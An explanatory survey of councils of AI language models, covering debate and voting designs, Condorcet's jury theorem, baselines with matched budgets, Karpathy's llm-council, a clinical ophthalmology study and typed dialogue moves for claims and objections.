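# Councils of AI models: protocols for claims, objections and verdicts

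## What a council of models is and what it is measured against

A council of AI models is a group of language models that work on one question under a fixed procedure and return one result. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to prompts. These programs make mistakes such as inventing facts, getting arithmetic wrong and overlooking problems that a careful reader would catch. The hope is that several models, like the members of an editorial board, will catch what one of them misses. Whether this works has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what the council is compared with.

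Suppose three council members, A, B and C, review the claim that a software patch fixes a crash and changes nothing else. B objects that callers (other parts of the program that use the patched code) now get an error if they pass an empty list. A answers that a test covers that case.

A *member* is one model or one separately prompted copy of a model, so A, B and C could be models from three companies or the same model run three times. A *claim* is a statement by a member that others can support or attack. An *objection* names a claim and gives a reason to reject or change it. B objects only to the second half of the claim about the patch, since the crash may well be gone even if empty lists now fail. A *round* is one pass in which members read each other's contributions and may revise their own.

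Some councils have a *chair*, a model that runs the session or writes the joint answer from the members' contributions. A *judge* is a model or person outside the discussion who picks the winner or scores the output. The two roles are easy to mix up when reading experiments. A chair's mistakes end up in the council's answer, while a judge's mistakes can make the council look better or worse than it is.

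### Peers and advocates

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different designs. In one, peers discuss a question to answer it well. In the other, advocates argue opposite sides before a judge, and each tries to win. If A and B are peers, B should drop its objection as soon as A's test settles the matter. If they are advocates, B's job is to attack the patch, so it keeps looking for faults whatever the test shows, and C or a human reviewer decides who made the better case. Peers may agree too soon, while an advocate may win with a bad argument that sounds good.

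The advocate design came first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements, until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and an agent that switches to a new answer halfway concedes defeat. They meant the game for training models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided; after training, a model can answer without holding the debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the peer design its usual form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer separately, each copy then reads the others' answers and writes an updated one, and the step repeats. The research literature calls this *multi-agent debate*, and most later versions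 end with a vote. Liang and colleagues (2023) mixed the two designs in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They put two models on opposite sides with a third as judge, but told the debaters that the objective was to find the correct answer.

Later papers have not always distinguished these designs. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats Du's peers and Liang's opponents under one heading, and *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) lists the proposal by Irving and colleagues as a form of voting. Readers therefore need to know which design an experiment used, because a finding that peers talk each other into errors is weak evidence about advocates before a judge, and vice versa.

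### The simpler methods

Most experiments report *accuracy*, the share of questions that a method answers correctly. Where answers are hard to mark as right or wrong, researchers often report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's output. For verdicts that carry a probability, the *Brier score* is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A member that gives the patch claim 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Expected calibration error groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of correct verdicts in each group. A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured figure that shows how far chance in the sample could have moved it. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna,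 2026), the 95% interval extends at most 3 points either way with 1,017 questions and almost 10 points with 100.

The baseline that takes the least compute is a single model. It is a weak standard, but councils do not always meet it. Prakash built a council of four members with different roles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested it on 40 non-routine tasks. The council beat an unstructured debate by 0.95 points on a quality score (95% interval 0.41 to 1.54), and that comparison alone would have suggested that it was a success. But it scored 0.60 points lower than a single model on overall quality (interval 0.15 to 1.06) and used about 62 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

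A second rival is one model that corrects itself. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) defines the strict version: the same model writes, criticises and revises an answer, without tools, an answer key or human feedback. Its value seems to vary by task. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, a round of self-criticism raised a single model's score from 67.0% to 72.1% on arithmetic, but lowered it from 77.0% to 75.0% on school maths problems and from 63.9% to 57.7% on exam questions. Each figure has a margin of four to five points, so none of these changes is firm. Stronger models may not be better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a set of 500 maths problems and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and repaired 16.7%. The DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, though, so its rate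 rests on about five repairs.

Other members may be better than a model at criticising its answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would catch elsewhere. On one set of maths problems, errors presented as coming from outside drew 179.5% more of the words that signal a correction, such as "but" and "however". In a council, one member's errors reach the others from outside. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested roughly this idea with teams of ten copies of a small model. They compared copies that read each other's reasoning before revising with copies that each revised their own answer alone. Reading the others' reasoning used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and gave equal or lower accuracy. Because the control also had ten copies, the result is evidence against exchanging reasoning, but it doesn't show whether ten members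 beat a single self-correcting model.

*Self-consistency* involves no criticism. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked one model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it wrote out its reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples, the score of Google's PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The method needs answers that can be counted, such as a yes or no on the patch. Applying it to five differently worded reviews of the patch would also require a rule for deciding when two texts agree.

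A *majority vote* is the same count over independent answers from any source, including different models. The name is slightly inaccurate, because with more than two options the winner may have less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) point out in *Debate or Vote* that such a vote is a multi-agent debate with zero rounds. It is therefore the natural control, since any improvement a council makes on the vote over its members' first answers comes from the discussion.

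The last baseline is a judge that reads several drafts and picks the best, which also works for long answers. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models drafted answers to 270 questions and GPT-4o chose one draft for each. *DeliberationBench* reports a win rate of 82.5% for this method, against 13.8% for the best of three more elaborate procedures, in which models defended the drafts against each other before GPT-4o chose. The gap is probably overstated, because GPT-4o both chose the simple method's answers and scored them, and a second scoring model agreed with its scores only 68.4% of the time. Still, a council ought to beat this baseline, since picking a draft took 6,400 tokens per question and the defended version took almost 16,000.

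### Why a vote helps at all

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that A, B and C each judge the patch claim correctly with probability 0.7, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three members that are each right 70% of the time thus give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time, without communicating. The gain comes from cases where one member is wrong and the other two outvote it. With five such members, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the members are weak. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

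The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a choice between two options, with two premises. Each voter must be right more than half the time (competence), and one voter being right must not make another more likely to be right (independence). The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. With more than two options, the first premise can be weaker. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote finds the right answer as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any other option, even if they pick it well under half the time. Their general bound can require many voters. If there are four options, and each voter picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, the bound is informative only above 100 voters. In the same case, a vote of three already raises accuracy from 40% to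 44.8% if ties are broken at random.

Keeping members from seeing each other's answers is not enough to make their errors independent. Voters who rely on the same evidence and habits of thought tend to err together, and language models share much of their training text. If three members are each right 70% of the time and their errors coincide completely, the council is also right 70% of the time.

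Repeated samples from one model have this problem because, although they are independent draws on any given question, the chance of a right answer differs from question to question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on two thirds of all questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A vote of three raises accuracy to 99.3% on the easy questions but lowers it to 10.4% on the hard ones, so the average is 69.7%, no better than a single sample. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between the two premises, because holding more of the circumstances fixed to make the votes independent makes it more likely that voters are incompetent in some of those circumstances.

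*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding that majority voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares voting on every question with an ideal rule that uses voting only where it helps. In all 12 test cases with small models, the ideal rule was 9% to 74% more accurate in relative terms and used less than a third of the computing. Nobody has such a rule in practice, but the gap gives an idea of how often voting does harm.

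### Equal budgets

A council of three models that talks for three rounds produces nine answers, and a vote over nine answers would beat a single answer even without discussion. Early comparisons did not account for this. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic test, one model scored 67.0%, a majority vote of three copies scored 69.0%, and a debate between three copies scored 81.8%. But the vote used three answers per question, while the debate used at least six because it ran for two rounds.

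*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compares debate with voting on matched budgets. For each of 23 openly available models, it compares a three-round debate among three copies with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, using 100 questions from each of four tests.

| Test (average accuracy, %) | One model alone | Debate, 3 copies × 3 rounds | Vote over 9 answers |
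|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

The debate scores four points higher than a single model but has no advantage over the vote. The two methods are statistically indistinguishable on three of the tests, and the vote wins by 2.3 points on common sense. Even this comparison somewhat favours the debate, because it matches the number of answers but not the number of tokens. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens because members reread one another's reasoning every round.

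Ferreira and colleagues deliberately used small models in this experiment, because the strongest models make too few errors on such tests for any method to correct. They also found that a technical fault can easily skew the result. Some debate transcripts had grown longer than the model could take in, and fixing this alone moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it.

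## Independent answers, anonymous review and a chair

Many people know the idea of a council from *llm-council*, a small web app that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released in late 2025. It looks like ChatGPT but sends each question to several models. In Karpathy's description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the models answer the question, then review and rank each other's answers, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* reported that he wrote the program quickly, with a lot of help from AI, and announced that he would not support it.

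The program automates what programmers already do by hand. *The Star Chamber*, a blog post by the company Mozilla.ai, describes the routine. Programmers ask Claude a question, doubt the answer, try ChatGPT, paste the result into Gemini for a third opinion and reconcile the three in their heads. After a few rounds of copying, they are tempted to settle for "good enough". Mozilla.ai instead has a panel of models review the same code.

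### The three stages

In the first stage of Karpathy's council, the program sends the question to all members at the same time. No member sees another's answer, so none can copy it or be influenced by it. This protects the independence that voting relies on, as far as a procedure can, but members cannot divide up the work or ask each other anything. If a model fails to respond, the session continues without it.

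In the second stage, the program replaces the members' names with letters and sends all the answers to every member. Removing the names should keep a model from favouring its own answer or a famous model's. Each member comments on the strengths and weaknesses of every answer, including its own, and then ranks the answers from best to worst. The program then averages each answer's ranks.

The anonymity is weaker than it looks, because the letters follow the order in which the program lists the models. The same model is therefore "Response A" every time unless one drops out, and if reviewers tend to favour whatever comes first, that model benefits in every session. The program can also misread the rankings. It looks for a fixed heading above the list, and if a reviewer omits the heading, it takes the letters in the order they appear in the text, which may be the order in which the reviewer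 discussed the answers rather than their order of merit.

In the third stage, the chair receives the question, all the answers and the full text of the reviews, and writes one reply. It can combine a good diagnosis from one answer with a good plan from another, which a vote cannot do. But the chair is a single model and is not required to follow the reviews. It sees the members' names attached to their answers, while the reviews still refer to letters. The program doesn't tell it which letter stands for which member, so it has to match them by order or content. It doesn't receive the average ranks either. With four members, the procedure takes nine model calls: four answers, four reviews and the final reply.

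### How a ranking loses an objection

Suppose A, B and C each write a full review of the software patch. Only B notices that callers now get an error if they pass an empty list, but B also misreads an unrelated function. A ranks the reviews A, C, B. B ranks them B, C, A, and C ranks them C, A, B. The average ranks are 1.67 for C, 2 for A and 2.33 for B, so the review with the most important objection comes last. (Each member put its own review first, but these self-votes cancel out. They would distort the result if only some members favoured themselves.)

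A ranking compares whole answers, so B's rank has to reflect both the good objection and the misreading, and nobody can tell from the number which of them mattered. The chair still reads the objection and may well use it. But A never has to say whether a test covers empty lists, and the chair can leave the point out without giving a reason. Unless the council labels each objection and ties it to a claim, a reader of the session can't easily check which objections went unanswered.

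Hiding names also has a drawback. Kaushal and Singh point out that a model's identity is a useful signal of how reliable its answer is. If B has been right about empty lists in the last ten patches, A and C could assess its objection better if it carried B's name.

### Better than the average member

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptation of Karpathy's code on 100 written cases of eye disease. Five ophthalmologists had created the cases for an earlier study. The cases covered ten subspecialties, from glaucoma to eye cancer, and each came with a correct diagnosis and a text on alternatives and treatment. They became public in October 2025, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers.

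The study had three councils of four models: one of commercial flagships (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro), one of faster commercial models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2) and one of open models (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B). In each council, the member ranked highest on a public leaderboard also served as chair. Every member gave one diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps. After the anonymous ranking, the chair wrote an answer in the same format. Misaghi and colleagues added an instruction to settle disagreements in favour of higher-ranked answers, which would make it even harder for B's objection to affect the chair's answer.

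Claude Opus 4.6 graded all 1,500 answers against the ophthalmologists' texts, without knowing which came from a council. It marked an answer as harmful if a patient could plausibly be hurt by following it, whether because of bad advice, a missing step or a wrong diagnosis. The table shows the grades for the members' answers before deliberation and the council's answers after it. The member with the best diagnosis grades did not always give the fewest harmful answers.

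| Council | Correct diagnosis (%): average member | Best member | Council | Harmful answers (%): average member | Best member | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 90.8 | 95 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 95 | 22.5 | 7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 10 |
| Fast | 86.5 | 95 (GPT-5.2) | 96 | 31.8 | 9 (GPT-5.2) | 16 |
| Open | 83.2 | 92 (Kimi K2) | 91 | 38.5 | 28 (Kimi K2) | 22 |

Each council beats its average member. The gain in correct diagnoses is 4.25 points for the flagships (95% interval 0.45 to 8.05), 9.5 for the fast models (5.31 to 13.59) and 7.75 for the open ones (4.17 to 11.33). The share of harmful answers falls by 12.5 to 16.5 points. The councils' treatment plans are also complete more often (80% against 64.8% for the flagships).

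These comparisons show that a council is better than picking one of its members at random. Someone who can afford four models would more likely pick a good one, and the council's advantage mostly disappears when it is compared with its best member. On diagnosis, the councils were within one case of their best member. On harm, GPT-5.2 alone did better than its council by 7 points (interval 1.28 to 12.72). The council gave a harmful answer in eight cases where GPT-5.2 gave a safe one, and the reverse happened in only one case. GPT-5.2 Pro also wrote complete plans 90% of the time, compared with 80% for its council. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker peers may dilute a strong member's answer.

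The comparison with the best member is a little unfair to the councils, because the best member is chosen after the scores are known. The open council also had the lowest harm rate in its group, 22% against 28% for Kimi K2. But this lead depends on the grader. When OpenAI's o4-mini graded the same answers, the open council's harm rate was 36%, against 32% for its best member, GLM 4.7. On diagnosis, o4-mini scored all three councils one or two points above their best members, but that difference is too small to be reliable with 100 cases.

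The two graders agreed on 96.7% of diagnoses but only 82.4% of harm ratings. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for diagnoses, 0.60 for harm and about 0.35 for the completeness of treatment plans. The study's most interesting results, on harm and treatment, are its least certain because the graders agreed less on them and no doctor graded the answers.

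Among harmful answers, 60.4% of those from councils were harmful only because they left something out, compared with 44.5% of those from members. Misaghi and colleagues suspect that the process drops relevant findings that too few members mention, as happened to B's objection in the example. But councils gave far fewer harmful answers overall, so about 13% of all their answers contained a harmful omission, compared with 24% of members' answers. Harmful advice fell more steeply, from about 17% of members' answers to 6% of councils' answers. Councils therefore seem to be better at removing bad advice than at adding what is missing.

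The study can't show which stage produced the gains. Misaghi and colleagues do not report a plain vote over the four diagnoses, which would have needed no reviews or chair. Treatment plans are harder to vote on, but the chair could have worked from the four answers without any reviews. If it did as well that way, the four review calls would be unnecessary.

### Picking a draft instead

Kaushal and Singh did test a simpler alternative, in which a judge picks the best of several drafts. It did clearly better than three council procedures. How much this result counts against other councils, including Karpathy's, depends on what those procedures were.

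The 270 questions had researched reference answers and covered factual knowledge, reasoning and specialist fields. Of these, 209 were of medium or high difficulty. The drafts came from GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. These were small models and no longer recent when the study appeared in 2026. In the first procedure, blind ranking, GPT-4o-mini ranked the five shuffled drafts and the top one became the answer. In the second, a model scored each draft on several criteria and the highest total won. In the third, a separate "defender" argued for each draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, and GPT-4o picked the winner. The three procedures had win rates of 3.2%, 0.6% and 13.8%, respectively, compared with 82.5% for the baseline.

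Blind ranking and the baseline are almost the same method. In both, one model reads five drafts and chooses one, using almost the same number of tokens. The main difference is that GPT-4o-mini chose in one case and GPT-4o in the other. GPT-4o then scored the results of both. The gap between 3.2% and 82.5% therefore mostly reflects whether the chooser was the same model as the scorer, and perhaps that GPT-4o was the better judge, so it is little evidence about deliberation.

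The debate is a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o made the final choice there too. It clearly lost to the baseline, and it did no better on hard questions (14.9%) than on easy ones (19.2%). Even where the drafts disagreed most, the baseline won 71.3% of the time and the debate 15.1%. Kaushal and Singh suggest, as one explanation, that debate rewards persuasive defenders over accurate drafts. That is plausible, because each defender had to defend its draft even if it was wrong.

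The four win rates add up to about 100%, so they look like the shares of questions on which each method came first, although Kaushal and Singh describe comparisons between each procedure and the baseline. If they are shares, an even result would be 25%, not 50%. It is also unclear how ties were counted when two methods chose the same member's draft. Random picks would match GPT-4o's choice about one time in five, and counting those cases as wins for the baseline would inflate its lead.

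The second scorer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not neutral, since it had written one of the five drafts for each question. It still agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, which would leave the baseline ahead on roughly 64% of all questions. The baseline therefore probably did win more often, though the size of its lead is less certain.

Kaushal and Singh show that a capable judge reading the drafts directly is hard to beat, and anyone with a capable chair already has such a judge. But none of the three procedures is Karpathy's council, because the members did not review each other's drafts, nobody revised a draft after an objection, and no chair combined the drafts into a new answer. The result also does not contradict the ophthalmology study, which compared councils with their members but not with a judge picking a draft.

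### A chair that steers the discussion

Karpathy's council doesn't show its members the reviews of their answers. Some councils add rounds in which members see them. In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025*, Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu (2025) built one for a competition on classifying tweets. The council had to decide whether each tweet made a scientific claim, whether it referred to a study, and whether it mentioned a scientific entity such as a university.

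Five small open models voted yes or no and gave their reasons. If at least four (80%) agreed, the session ended. Otherwise a sixth model, Llama 3.1, acted as chair. It summarised the discussion and pointed the members to the open issue, and they replied and voted again. This repeated until the votes reached the threshold or stopped changing, for at most five rounds. The majority in the last vote decided the answer, so unlike Karpathy's chair, this one influenced it only through its summaries.

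Saraç and colleagues print the record of a session about a news tweet on a Harvard admissions lawsuit. Three members said Harvard is a scientific entity, and two said the tweet concerned a legal case, not science. The chair asked whether naming Harvard was enough, and in the next round all five repeated their positions. The chair then asked whether the context mattered, and Phi-4, one of the two dissenters, changed its answer because of Harvard's strong reputation. The session ended with a yes, by four votes to one.

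The chair did well to identify the point that decided the verdict, which a ranking of five answers could easily have hidden. But the verdict was the same as in the first vote. Ten more contributions moved one member across the threshold, and no one properly answered the remaining dissenter's argument about context. Phi-4 had no new evidence either, only a restatement of the majority's view. The instructions to each model, which were to work with the others "to reach consensus", may have encouraged this.

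On a development set of 137 tweets, the council averaged an F1 score of 0.863, against 0.739 for its best single member. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that belong in a category with the share of the category's tweets that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1. Saraç and colleagues do not give the score of the members' first votes, so the vote alone might account for much of the gain. They also chose the council because it did best on this set, and choosing a method this way tends to inflate its score.

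The council did less well in the final test, on 240 new tweets. It ranked first among the competitors at spotting references to studies, with a score of 0.781, but eighth out of ten on scientific claims and ninth out of ten on scientific entities. Its score on claims fell from 0.876 to 0.727. Half of the test tweets contained a claim, compared with a fifth in the development set, which if anything should have made a high score easier to reach.

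### Proposing and evaluating in turns

A more demanding design makes members answer the criticism they receive. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), three models alternate between proposing and evaluating. When proposing, each submits a solution. When evaluating, each scores the other two solutions from 0 to 100 and writes a reason for each score. The program leaves out a member's own solution, so members cannot vote for themselves. There is no chair. Scores are weighted to limit one evaluator's influence on any single proposal, and the solution with the highest peer score becomes the council's current answer.

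In the next round, members see the scores and the criticism of their own proposal. A new proposal must begin with a "Critique Integration" section explaining how the member used the feedback. This partly fixes the problem with rankings. The score still applies to a whole solution, but the criticism can address a particular step, and the author has to respond.

One recorded session concerned a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition: find the sum of all positive whole numbers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). Dividing the product by n + 2 leaves the same remainder as dividing 3 × 1 × 13 = 39, so n + 2 must divide 39. It can be 3, 13 or 39, so n is 1, 11 or 37, and the sum is 49. Google's Gemma 3 dropped the factor of 3, concluded that n + 2 must divide 13, and answered 11. Both other members pointed out the missing factor in their criticism. Gemma acknowledged the error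 in the second round and changed its answer to 49.

An average rank would have shown that Gemma's solution was the worst of the three, but not why. However, as in the Harvard session, the discussion corrected one member's answer without changing the verdict. The other two had answered 49 from the start, so a vote would have given the same result.

It is unclear whether the verdict itself improves in enough cases. Pecerskis and Smirnovs tested a council of small models on AIME and 344 hard programming tasks, and a council of larger models only on AIME.

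| Council and test (% correct) | Average member | Best member | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, AIME | 53.9 | 74.2 | 80.0 |
| Larger models, AIME | 73.3 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| Small models, programming | 40.8 | 52.9 | 71.2 |

Here the councils beat their best members as well as their average ones. The AIME results are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, which the councils repeated three or four times. The programming result is much stronger, at 18 points above the best member. The programming gain over the average member is less informative because one member, Qwen3-8B, returned no answer to 204 of the 344 tasks when working alone, and each of these counted as wrong.

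In this study, roughly half of the programming council's lead over its best member came after members had seen the criticism, as did nearly all of the lead for the council of larger models on AIME. After the first round, when members had only scored each other's independent solutions, the programming council's answer was right 61.9% of the time. This rose to 71.2% after an average of 2.9 rounds. For the larger models on AIME, the figure rose from 82.2% to 90.0% after an average of 2.7 rounds.

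That is better evidence for replying to objections than Karpathy's design or the tweet council provides, though the reviewers were unreliable. In early runs, members gave each other high scores without checking, so Pecerskis and Smirnovs told them to be sceptical and score harshly. Even then, Gemma endorsed 48.6% of wrong AIME solutions. The three larger models graded more accurately overall, but each still endorsed between 36% and 39% of the wrong solutions.

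More rounds also produce more attempts, in this case nearly nine solutions per task. Pecerskis and Smirnovs do not report results for the same peers scoring nine independent solutions in a single round, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the objections.

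## Typed moves for claims and objections

In the council designed by Pecerskis and Smirnovs, members have to explain how they used the criticism of their last proposal. Both the criticism and the explanation are ordinary prose, so the program running the session can't check whether a member addressed every point or only the easy ones. It can't even identify which sentences are criticisms. "Callers now get an error if they pass an empty list" could be an objection to the patch, a neutral description of it or a reason to prefer a different fix. A person could usually tell from the context, but a program that only stores text can't, so it can't require an answer to the objection or list it as unresolved.

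*Typed moves* avoid this problem. A member labels each contribution with what it does, such as propose, challenge or concede, and usually names the earlier contribution it responds to. If B files its sentence as a challenge to A's claim that the patch changes nothing else, the program can pass the challenge to A, wait for a reply and flag the point if none comes. The program can do this without any information about empty lists.

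### From speech acts to dialogue games

In lectures at Harvard in 1955, the philosopher of language J. L. Austin developed the idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I resign" is resigning, not describing a resignation. In 1969, John Searle turned this idea into a systematic theory in which the basic units of communication are acts such as requesting and promising, not sentences. People can use the same sentence for different acts. "Is there any salt?" is a request at the dinner table and a plain question in a stockroom.

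Dialogue games add rules about which act may follow which. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005), every move either attacks an earlier move by the other participant or surrenders to it. In a later survey, Prakken credits Charles Hamblin, author of *Fallacies* (1970), with starting the formal study of such games for persuasion. Researchers in AI, law and computer tutoring took it up later. In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue, including persuasion, which starts from a conflict of opinion, and inquiry, in which the participants look for an answer together. A council of peers is closer to an inquiry, but the best-known rules for challenging and conceding were written for persuasion.

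The central concept in these games is *commitment*. A speaker is committed to whatever it has asserted or accepted and not yet withdrawn, and others can hold it to that. Hamblin proposed keeping a public list of each speaker's commitments, called a commitment store. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) uses these stores and adds a second store for what the whole group has agreed. Some moves add a statement to both stores, while others change neither. A participant's store contains only the knowledge it has made public, so a commitment is not the same as a belief. This suits language models because the program can track what a model has asserted without anyone having to settle what, if anything, it believes.

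*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) implements a later version of Prakken's game as PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models debate British politics. PERSUASIO has six moves. In the table, X is any statement and R is a reason.

| Move | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim X | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede X, question X | Adds X |
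| Ask why X | Give a reason for X, retract X | None |
| X since R | Ask why R, concede R, question R | Adds X and R |
| Question X | Claim X, claim the opposite, retract X | None |
| Concede X | None | Adds X |
| Retract X | None | Removes X |

The second row makes commitment matter, because a speaker who is asked why must either give a reason or retract the claim. The rules let speakers return to older moves, so an objection can go unanswered for several turns, but the program keeps track of it. A debate ends when one side concedes the other's opening claim or retracts its own.

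Participants on this platform write ordinary sentences, and a language model assigns each sentence to one of the six moves. In another step, a model decides whether two differently worded statements express the same commitment. Participants don't have to label their own moves, but the labels are only as accurate as the model's reading. If the model mistakes a polite "fair enough" for a concession of the opening claim, the debate ends.

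Robinson and colleagues collected 192 debates among 13 students and nine setups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts for persuasiveness ranked all nine model setups above every student, although they often disagreed with one another on individual pairs. When participants were ranked by who won under the rules of the game, the models did substantially worse and the students were competitive with them. Adding helper models, including one that worked out the permitted replies and one that picked the most persuasive sentences, widened the gap. Persuasive writing is therefore a poor guide to how well a speaker will do when it has to defend its claims. Winning the game does not prove that a speaker is right either, since the loser may have given up a sound claim.

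### Fourteen acts and a shared workspace

Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), the four-member council that Prakash compared with a single model, has a much larger vocabulary of 14 acts, grouped into six families. Prakash justifies each family by naming the failure he expects if it is missing.

| Family | Acts | Expected failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | Frame, clarify, reframe | The group solves the wrong problem |
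| Generative | Propose, extend, spawn | The group settles on the first idea |
| Critical | Ask, challenge | Proposals pass unexamined |
| Integrative | Bridge, synthesise, recall | The result is a list of views |
| Epistemic | Ground, update | Nobody cites evidence or admits a change of mind |
| Decisional | Recommend | The discussion never ends |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. *Ground* ties a point to evidence or a constraint, *spawn* opens a separate session on part of the problem, and *recall* brings back that session's result. The failures in the last column are the reasoning behind the design rather than findings, because Prakash did not test the council with each family removed in turn.

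Each move has two more labels, a stance and an intent. The stance is exploratory, analytical, critical, integrative, reflective or decisional. The intent is the specific purpose, such as testing an assumption or resolving an ambiguity. In Prakash's sample record, a member challenges contribution 31 with a critical stance and the intent of testing an assumption. The record also gives the member's confidence (0.78) and marks the move as "hard", meaning the member commits to it, whereas a "soft" move is tentative. The intent seems more useful than the stance. A challenge will nearly always be critical, so the stance adds little to it, but the other member can tell from the intent what kind of reply would help.

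DCI also describes which replies an act invites. A challenge invites the other member to defend, refine, update or concede. A synthesis invites the others to affirm it, sharpen it, point out an omission or recommend a next step. Of these replies, only *update* and *recommend* are among the 14 acts. If A wants to defend its claim against B's challenge, it has to label the defence as another act, perhaps *ground* or *clarify*. If it wants to concede, the nearest act is *update*. A program looking for the outcome of B's challenge would find a reply aimed at it but couldn't tell from the act alone whether A had conceded. Prakash describes a check on the form of each move, but no rule that every challenge must get a reply.

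The four members have different roles. The Framer works out what the problem is, the Explorer looks for new options, the Challenger searches for weak points and the Integrator combines the results. The prompts describe each member's focus, preferred acts and known limitations. Roles don't restrict what members may do, so the Challenger can propose and the Explorer can challenge. Prakash warns that in sessions of three or more rounds members may drift out of their roles, for instance when a Challenger starts proposing solutions and stops testing other members' solutions.

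All four write to a shared workspace, which has sections for the group's view of the problem, different ways of framing it, emerging ideas, tensions, the synthesis so far and next actions. An act changes the relevant section instead of adding another message to a transcript. The tensions section is the most important for objections. Each tension has its own entry, which records which positions conflict, what evidence supports each side and what would resolve the conflict. The entry stays in the workspace until somebody deals with it, whereas a disagreement in an ordinary transcript tends to disappear from view once the conversation moves on.

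In one of Prakash's sessions, for example, the council had to design a system that handles 100,000 events per second, delivers each exactly once and keeps a full audit trail, with four engineers and three months. The Framer asked whether "exactly once" covered only an event's arrival or also everything that happens afterwards. The Explorer proposed a permanent, blockchain-style ledger. The Challenger doubted that the team could meet the requirements in three months. In the next phase, the Framer suggested that the system could deliver an event more than once as long as it processed the event only once, which is far easier to build. The Challenger also objected that the ledger was too large a project for four people. The workspace listed a tension between correctness and feasibility and another between the ledger's elegance and its risk.

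The most useful contribution in this session was a reframing, which was neither an ordinary proposal nor a challenge. This is the best argument for a vocabulary of more than two or three acts, although the Framer could have written the same thing in plain prose. Prakash found no significant difference in quality when members went through the same stages in free text, so the main reason to use labels is the record they leave.

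### Three moves in a fixed format

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, use only three moves: propose, challenge and concede. They chose a small set because they calculate the council's verdict from which models backed or rejected each answer. Three models answer a question over three rounds. Each model proposes an answer in the first round, then reads the earlier moves and chooses its next move in each of the other two.

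Members write their moves in JSON, a common data format with named fields. A proposal contains an answer, 50 to 200 words of reasoning, a list of evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. A challenge contains the number of its target, a reason, evidence and a confidence. A concession identifies its target and how strongly the member agrees with it. Evidence must be specific, such as a source, a theorem or a step in a calculation, and the instructions rule out appeals to "expert consensus". A member that has only an argument must write "reasoning-only" in the evidence field, so readers can see which members claim to base their objections on a fact that someone could look up.

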